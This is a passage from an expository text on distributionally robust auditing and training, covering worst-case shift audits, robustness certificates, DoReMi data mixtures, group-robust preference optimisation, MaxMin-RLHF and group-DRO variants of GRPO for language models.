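The reviewer then limits the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squares) to some λ and maximises the quadratic within that limit. This is the well-studied *trust region problem*, which isn't convex but can be solved efficiently with specialised algorithms. If the example allows separate changes for healthy and sick patients, with λ = 1, the solution adds 0.95 to the log-odds of testing for the healthy and subtracts 0.32 for the sick. Testing rises from 10% to 22% among the healthy and falls from 80% to 74% among the sick, giving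 a loss of 0.112. The reviewer can also use a different quadratic limit to allow larger changes in some directions than in others.

### A test on generated faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 that predicts gender from a picture of a face. They trained an image generator on CelebA and used it to produce faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, glasses and lipstick. They wrote the rules for how common each attribute was, so they could change them, generate new faces and measure the model's true accuracy after a shift.

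Eight attributes could change, through 31 parameters in total. The researchers searched for the worst shift on 100 separate validation sets of 1,000 faces, once with the quadratic approximation and once with reweighting. Accuracy before any shift was 91.2%. The table gives average accuracies after the shifts:

| Limit λ | Shift found by approximation: true accuracy | Estimated by approximation | Estimated by reweighting | Shift found by reweighting: true accuracy | Estimated by reweighting |
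|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

At λ = 2, the approximation found a more harmful shift than reweighting did on 96% of the validation sets, and took 0.01 seconds on average compared with 2.14 for reweighting. Reweighting greatly exaggerated the harm of the shifts it chose, but gave good estimates for shifts found by the approximation. A reviewer can therefore search with the approximation and measure with reweighting. In this experiment, that combination gave average estimates within 2.5 points of the true accuracy at every λ. At λ = 10, however, reweighting found the more harmful shift, so the approximation can miss the worst case when the permitted changes are large.

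One typical shift at λ = 2 raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%, among other changes. Accuracy fell by about 3.8 points, more than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. The model was probably using baldness and lipstick as signs of gender.

Because reviewers of real systems don't write the rules that generate their data, they need to know which mechanisms may change and which variables each one depends on, and their data must include those variables. Suppose doctors test older patients more often, but the reviewer models a change in testing given disease status alone and keeps the link between testing and age fixed. In the reviewer's model, more testing would then make the population older, which no testing policy can do.

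The method also requires the shifting distributions to belong to an exponential family. This always holds for categorical variables but limits which distributions of continuous variables the method can handle. Changing the attributes of faces also can't produce a new kind of picture with the same attributes, such as one from a different camera. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may be misleadingly low if the reviewer leaves out an important change.

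### Certifying the smallest acceptable share

Li and colleagues keep the share but don't require the reviewer to choose it in advance. The reviewer plots the worst-case loss for every s, sets the highest acceptable loss, and finds

s* = the smallest s at which the worst-case loss is acceptable

They call s* a *certificate of robustness*, and a smaller s* means a more robust model. Suppose the highest acceptable loss in the hospital example is 0.20. If nothing is held fixed, as in their method, s* is 0.32, so the model's loss is acceptable on every subpopulation defined by disease and testing that contains at least 32% of patients.

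If the reviewer holds disease status fixed, as in the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues, s* falls to 0.24. At that share, the worst policy tests 41% of healthy patients and 17% of sick ones. Doctors can judge whether that policy is plausible, though they may find it hard to judge a share of 0.24 directly.

Li and colleagues estimate the worst-case loss with a close variant of the cross-fitting procedure described earlier, but their estimate of s* leaves out the correction for errors in the predicted losses. The uncorrected worst-case loss falls as s grows, so a binary search can find the smallest s at which it is acceptable. But if the regression model smooths away a small region of high loss, the certificate will look better than it should.

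Their first case study compares four models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients. Earlier research had found that simple linear regression had an average loss at least as low as that of more complex models. Li and colleagues found that its worst-case loss also closely matched that of ridge regression, random forests and XGBoost over a range of subpopulation shares down to 5%. For all four models, the worst-case loss at 5% was far above the average loss, up to six times as high. The study therefore supports choosing the simplest model, but doesn't show that any of the four is safe for every kind of patient.

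The second case study uses FMoW, the satellite-image dataset described earlier. The researchers audited four networks on images taken up to 2013, then tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. Three of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, on 400 million image-text pairs.

| Model | Accuracy, up to 2013 | Loss, up to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
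|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

(IRM, invariant risk minimisation, penalises features whose best classifier differs between regions or periods.)

The IRM model had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but CLIP WiSE-FT clearly had the lowest worst-case loss, especially for small subpopulations. CLIP WiSE-FT then did best on the later images. The result is useful because the audit used no later data. But it is one comparison of four models, and the researchers included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had found it robust.

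Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be "overly conservative" when the variables have a natural geometry, as age does. The worst subpopulation could combine patients aged 41 and 67 and leave out everyone in between, although a real change in the population would probably affect neighbouring ages together. The result also depends on which variables are included. Adding the true land-use class for FMoW made worst-case performance considerably worse, because the worst subpopulation could then be concentrated in the hardest classes.

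A reviewer who doesn't want the result to depend on a single share can average the worst-case losses over several shares. In the hospital example with disease status fixed, equal weights on s = 1 and s = 0.1 give an average of (0.077 + 0.360)/2 = 0.219. The average summarises the curve more fully, but the reviewer still has to justify the choice of shares and weights.

### Where the bound can come from

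A reviewer can ask experts which changes are realistic. Thams and colleagues illustrate this with their simulated hospital, where the model's accuracy is 75%. With no limit on the change, the worst policy tests only healthy patients, and accuracy falls to 16%. Limiting the extra change for sick patients to 1 in either direction raises worst-case accuracy to 50%, but the worst policy then tests nobody. If the change must instead be the same for all patients and can lower the overall testing rate from 50% to no lower than 30%, worst-case accuracy is 69%.

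Each restriction is reasonable, but together they turn a very bad result into a fairly good one. The proposed procedure shows the experts each worst case and its loss, which could tempt a developer to rule out policies because the model fails under them. It would be safer for the experts to set the limits before seeing any losses.

Past variation between sites is a less subjective basis for setting the limit. In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues chose s to match hospital B's testing rate. The two hospitals' rates of 11% and 23% differ by 0.88 in log-odds, so a limit of 0.9 in either direction would just cover that difference.

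Data from many hospitals would be better than data from one pair. If the next hospital resembles a random draw from the same population as n earlier ones, it has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside their range. That is 20% with nine hospitals and 5% with 39. Even a large dataset shows variation only in the variables recorded, and a new treatment or guideline may change all hospitals at once.

The third option is to start from a performance requirement, as the certificate does. This suits a regulator who knows how much error patients can tolerate but not how hospitals will change. It shows how large a shift the model can withstand, but someone still has to decide whether larger shifts are likely. Li and colleagues also suggest basing the share on the size of a known group. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the patients, so auditing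 at s = 0.05 covers every group of at least that size.

The bound on the shift can change which model a developer should choose. In one of Thams and colleagues' simulations, a model that predicts disease from age alone has the same loss under every testing policy. A model that also uses test results does worse than the age model if testing falls very sharply, but for log-odds changes of up to 1.5 in either direction, its worst-case loss is lower. A developer who insisted on robustness to every conceivable policy would therefore choose the age model and lose the useful information in the test results.

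### Which shifts occur in real data

The reviewer has to decide what kind of shift to allow as well as how large it can be. An *X-shift* changes how common different inputs are, while a *Y|X-shift* changes how often a given input has a given label. The testing example includes a Y|X-shift. At δ = 1, the share of tested patients who are sick falls from 47% to 30%, so having a test becomes weaker evidence of disease. An audit that allows only X-shifts would not include this change.

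Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the relationship between inputs and labels (Y|X-shifts) were the most common, although existing benchmarks implicitly focused on changes in the inputs (X-shifts). Five datasets can't establish how common each kind is in general, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the relationship between inputs and labels is fixed in tabular data.

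*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains why shifts in tables often differ from shifts in vision. People usually label similar images consistently wherever the images come from, so shifts in vision tend to be X-shifts. Tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome, and when these differ between places, people with identical records have different outcomes. The paper tests this setting on 7,650 shifts between places, using three datasets on income, mobility and public health insurance. It also warns that data from the original place may contain little information about the new one. A reviewer can't solve that problem by choosing a better s or λ, because the missing variable is in neither the audit nor the model.

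Evidence from other kinds of tabular data is still limited. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that the subject had received little research attention and assembled 15 classification tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own shift. Such collections can show how far real populations have differed, but a hospital would still need records from comparable hospitals to set its own limit.

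*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a retitled revision of Liu and colleagues' paper, examines 60,000 configurations, including methods for distributionally robust training. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of hyperparameters affected performance more than the type or size of the uncertainty set. A developer training a model may therefore gain more from careful tuning than from refining the bound. In an audit, however, the bound alone can decide the outcome. With disease status fixed and a highest acceptable loss of 0.20, the hospital's model passes at s = 0.3, where its worst-case loss is 0.169, and fails at s = 0.2, where that loss is 0.234.

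## Group-based training of language models

Developers of language models can group training data by the source of the text, by the preferences of the people who judge the model's answers, or by the difficulty of practice problems. Researchers have applied group DRO to all three, but often for a purpose other than protecting the worst group.

### Choosing a mixture of pretraining text

A language model first learns to predict text from a large mixture of sources, its pretraining data, and developers must decide how much of each source to include. In a 2019 experiment on news and restaurant reviews, Oren and colleagues used a topic model to sort the sentences into ten topics. The adversary could raise a topic's weight to at most 1/s times its share of the data.

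Ordinary training on the mixture with 10% reviews gave a perplexity of 43 on new reviews, compared with 32 for a model trained only on reviews. Training against the topic adversary, with the topics held fixed, lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the difference. It also lowered perplexity by four points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

This result depended on measuring excess loss, because weighting by raw loss puts more weight on text that is hard to predict, even if the model cannot improve on it. For example, no model can get its average log loss on random digits below ln 10, or 2.30 per digit. Suppose a model has reached that limit on the digits, and the only other source is reviews, where its loss is 2.0 and a good model could reach 1.6. If the losses stay the same, ten updates of the group weights using raw loss and a step size of 1 put 95%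 of the weight on the digits. The same ten updates using excess loss, which is 0 for the digits and 0.4 for the reviews, put 98% of the weight on the reviews.

Oren and colleagues used a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to estimate how predictable each topic was. A model this simple overestimates the lowest possible loss, but that doesn't matter if the error is the same for every topic. Without correcting for predictability, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews.

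Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to choose the mixture for a much larger model. Their main dataset was The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers. Its creators had set the default proportions by judgement. DoReMi replaces them in four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference model on each source to update the weights.
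3. Average each source's weight over the whole training run, and discard the proxy.
4. Train the large model in the ordinary way on text drawn in these averaged proportions.

The large model had 8 billion parameters. With 280 million parameters each, the two small models together took 8% as much computation as the large one. The next table shows how the large model did with proxies of different sizes. Loss is the log loss on held-out text, and accuracy is the average over five tasks, mostly question answering.

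| Proxy size | Loss on the worst source | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 1.71 | 1.64 | 20.0% |
| 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 | 21.1% |
| 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 | 22.5% |
| 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 | 26.6% |
| 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22.4% |

With the 280-million-parameter proxy, accuracy rose by 6.5 points, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The other three proxies produced gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points. The mixture also varied with the proxy. The 280-million-parameter proxy raised Pile-CC, a set of web pages, from 11% to 61% of the data, while the 1-billion-parameter proxy gave it 12% and another web collection 33%. A developer who repeats the method with a different proxy may therefore get a quite different mixture.

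DoReMi improved both the worst source and the average, and loss fell on all 22 sources, even those whose share of the mixture had shrunk. Medical papers from PubMed Central went from 10.7% of the mixture to 0.5% with the 280-million-parameter proxy, yet the loss on them fell from 1.60 to 1.46. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, and few of nearly random text because its predictions are already close to random before training. They suggest that the text in between can then take up more of the mixture and help with the other sources. In a small simulation with one source of each kind, DoReMi gave 39% of the weight to the predictable source, 61% to the one in between and none to the random one, and predictions improved on all three.

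However, the model that group DRO actually trained, the proxy, was often worse than one trained on the default mixture:

| Size of proxy and main model | Worst-source loss, default mixture | DoReMi's proxy | DoReMi's main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

Group DRO is therefore useful here mainly for finding a data mixture. Its guarantee doesn't apply to the main model, because ordinary training of a neural network with fixed source weights need not minimise the worst-source loss. The experiments also confirm that raw loss is a risky objective. When Xie and colleagues had the adversary maximise it, the resulting mixture raised the 280-million-parameter model's worst-source loss from 2.39 to 2.66.

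The excess loss in DoReMi estimates how much the proxy model can still learn from a source. If the reference model predicts that source badly, the proxy can appear to have nothing left to learn from it. The method also counts a negative excess on any token (a word or part of a word) as zero. If half the tokens have an excess of 0.2 and half have −0.2, the true average is zero, but the method records 0.1.

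Repeating the procedure can improve the mixture, with each new reference model trained on the mixture from the previous round. On the dataset Google used for its GLaM model, a model trained on the first round's mixture did about as well as one trained on equal proportions. After a second round, the 8-billion-parameter model matched one trained on proportions GLaM's developers had tuned using the test tasks. Xie and colleagues also point to a public re-implementation, which has its own optimised weights for The Pile.

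Both datasets grouped text in advance by its source. This division is coarse, and Xie and colleagues propose clustering to find finer groups. They warn that with very fine groups the adversary could put all its weight on a few of the worst examples, as it did in Oren and colleagues' experiment without topics.

### Learning from people with different preferences

After pretraining, developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and train the model on which one they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of someone preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

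e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, and a model must assign a single probability p that a person prefers A. Ordinary training gives p = 0.8, with a log loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimising the larger loss gives p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for both.

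Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply this worst-group objective to methods that skip the reward model. One of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the language model π with its starting version π_ref. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function, β is a setting and

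h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The robust version averages this loss within each known group of people and minimises the largest of those averages.

The prompt also names the group, so when two groups disagree, the model can give A to one and B to the other instead of compromising. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the rewards are known and the model can represent any policy, the ordinary solution is also best for the worst group. The robust objective can therefore help only when the data or the model is limited, and they acknowledge that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

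The main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. These countries were the groups, fixed in advance. The experiment combined the robust objective with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO on the worst-performing country.

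The training shifted weight to two groups that were behind before this stage. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so weighting by group size alone would not have singled it out.

For each question, Ramesh and colleagues treated a country's most common answer as the preferred one, so a question on which Nigerians split 51 to 49 trains the model in the same way as one on which they nearly all agree. Robustness between countries therefore does not protect people who disagree with most of their own country.

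### Finding the groups from people's choices

A developer may not know which groups the annotators belong to. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from the annotators' choices. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. If r_u is the reward model for group u, the language model's objective is

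maximise over π: min over u of (average of r_u) − β × distance from π_ref

At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to raise it.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model, which learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, must serve a sufficiently distinctive group less well than a model made for that group would. The minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes rarer or more distinctive. This result counts against using a single reward model, but people who want incompatible answers will still have to compromise if they share one language model. In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. MaxMin could satisfy both preferences because a review can be short and positive.

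The larger experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 in place of human annotators. It covered three pairs of groups. With 60 simulated annotators split evenly between two groups, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. The researchers then compared MaxMin with a single reward model trained on even or uneven mixtures of the two groups' data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original Tulu model's for each group.

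| Pair of groups | Single reward, even mixture | Single reward, 10:1 mixture | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 mixture without lowering the majority's. But MaxMin seems to have used evenly split annotators, so the even mixture is the fairer comparison. Compared with the even mixture, MaxMin raised the lower of the two groups' win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points if each prompt counts once. The results concern the worst group, but they are weak evidence that MaxMin improves on balanced data.

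### Should the worst-off group decide?

The main objection to these objectives is that a very small group can have as much influence as everyone else combined. In the 80–20 example, if the minority shrinks to 1% of people, ordinary training gives p = 0.99, but the worst-group solution is still p = 0.5. If a clustering algorithm assigns the groups, a few careless annotators could form such a small group.

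A group whose members answer inconsistently has the same effect as a group with noisy labels. If its members choose between two answers at random, no model can get their log loss below 0.69, and the worst-case objective doesn't change when a group with a lower loss improves.

Chakraborty and colleagues defend the rule with the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the welfare of whoever is worst off. This principle justifies ignoring a group's size, but not spending effort on disagreement that training can't reduce. A developer could avoid that effort by using excess loss, as DoReMi does.

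Ramesh and colleagues accept that the rule may be too conservative and propose a compromise:

(1 − χ) × (weighted average of group losses) + χ × (largest group loss)

In the 80–20 example, with the average weighted by group size, χ = 0 gives p = 0.8 and χ = 0.25 gives p = 0.6. Once χ reaches 0.375, p is 0.5, so a moderate-looking setting can give the same result as the full worst-group rule. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

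Identifying the worst-off group also requires rewards on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model does not change the choices it predicts, because they depend only on differences between scores. But it could make that group always look better off than the others, so MaxMin would stop training for it. Measuring each group's improvement over the starting model would remove this arbitrary constant, but not differences in how strongly groups express their preferences.

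*MPO* (2025) relates MaxMin to the common alternative of maximising a weighted sum of several rewards. If an adversary chooses the weights to make that sum as small as possible, the result is the MaxMin objective. A developer who fixes the weights avoids giving one group control, but has to justify the weights.

### Reinforcement learning on prompts of different difficulty

Developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A common method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which a "group" is several answers to one prompt. Ramesh and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their own method.

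Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem and only one is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answer an *advantage* of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO has no adversary and doesn't compare groups of prompts.

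In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) add groups in the sense used by group DRO. They sort prompts into bins by how often at least one of eight answers has recently been right. Prompts with a rate below 10% go into bin 0, those between 10% and 20% into bin 1, and so on. The bin boundaries are fixed, but prompts move between bins as the model improves.

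Grouping problems by the model's current success rate changes what a worst-group objective can guarantee. The usual bound on the loss for any mixture of groups assumes that each group's contents stay the same. But if the model learns to solve a problem in bin 0, that problem leaves the bin, and those that remain still have a success rate below 10%.

Panaganti and colleagues test two methods separately. One of them, Prompt-GDRO, multiplies the advantages in each bin by a weight that grows exponentially with the bin's recent average loss. A high loss needn't mean that a bin is hard, because by the paper's formulas the advantages for a prompt add up to zero. Just after the model has produced its answers, the average loss is therefore also zero for every prompt, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model.

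The weight moved mainly to bins 6 to 8, which hold problems where the model gets at least one right answer in eight attempts 60–90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds only about 11–25% of the time, so these problems are still hard, but the model solves them often enough to learn from them. On a problem in bin 0, four answers would all be wrong at least 95% of the time. Their advantages would then all be zero, so a larger weight would have no effect.

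Rollout-GDRO varies how many answers the model gives to each prompt while keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues show that, to reduce noise in training, the number of answers per prompt should be proportional to the square root of the variance of the prompt's bin. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is two answers per prompt in the first and six in the second. This lowers their measure of noise to 1.0, from 1.25 with four answers per prompt in both. The allocation is meant to help the model learn, so it isn't adversarial in the usual sense, despite the method's name.

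They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was right on the evaluation benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The average gains are between 4.9 and 7.4 points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 9% to 13%. Some of the improvement may be luck, because each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. On AIME, a competition that was the hardest benchmark for every model, single-answer accuracy rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points. That is only 6 to 13 more correct answers out of the 480 each model gave to two years of problems.

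The paper gives worst-group results only for a small study of Prompt-GDRO on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. Worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a version of group DRO based on problem classes, and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. The class-based version therefore achieved most of the gain over GRPO without sorting prompts by the model's own success rate.
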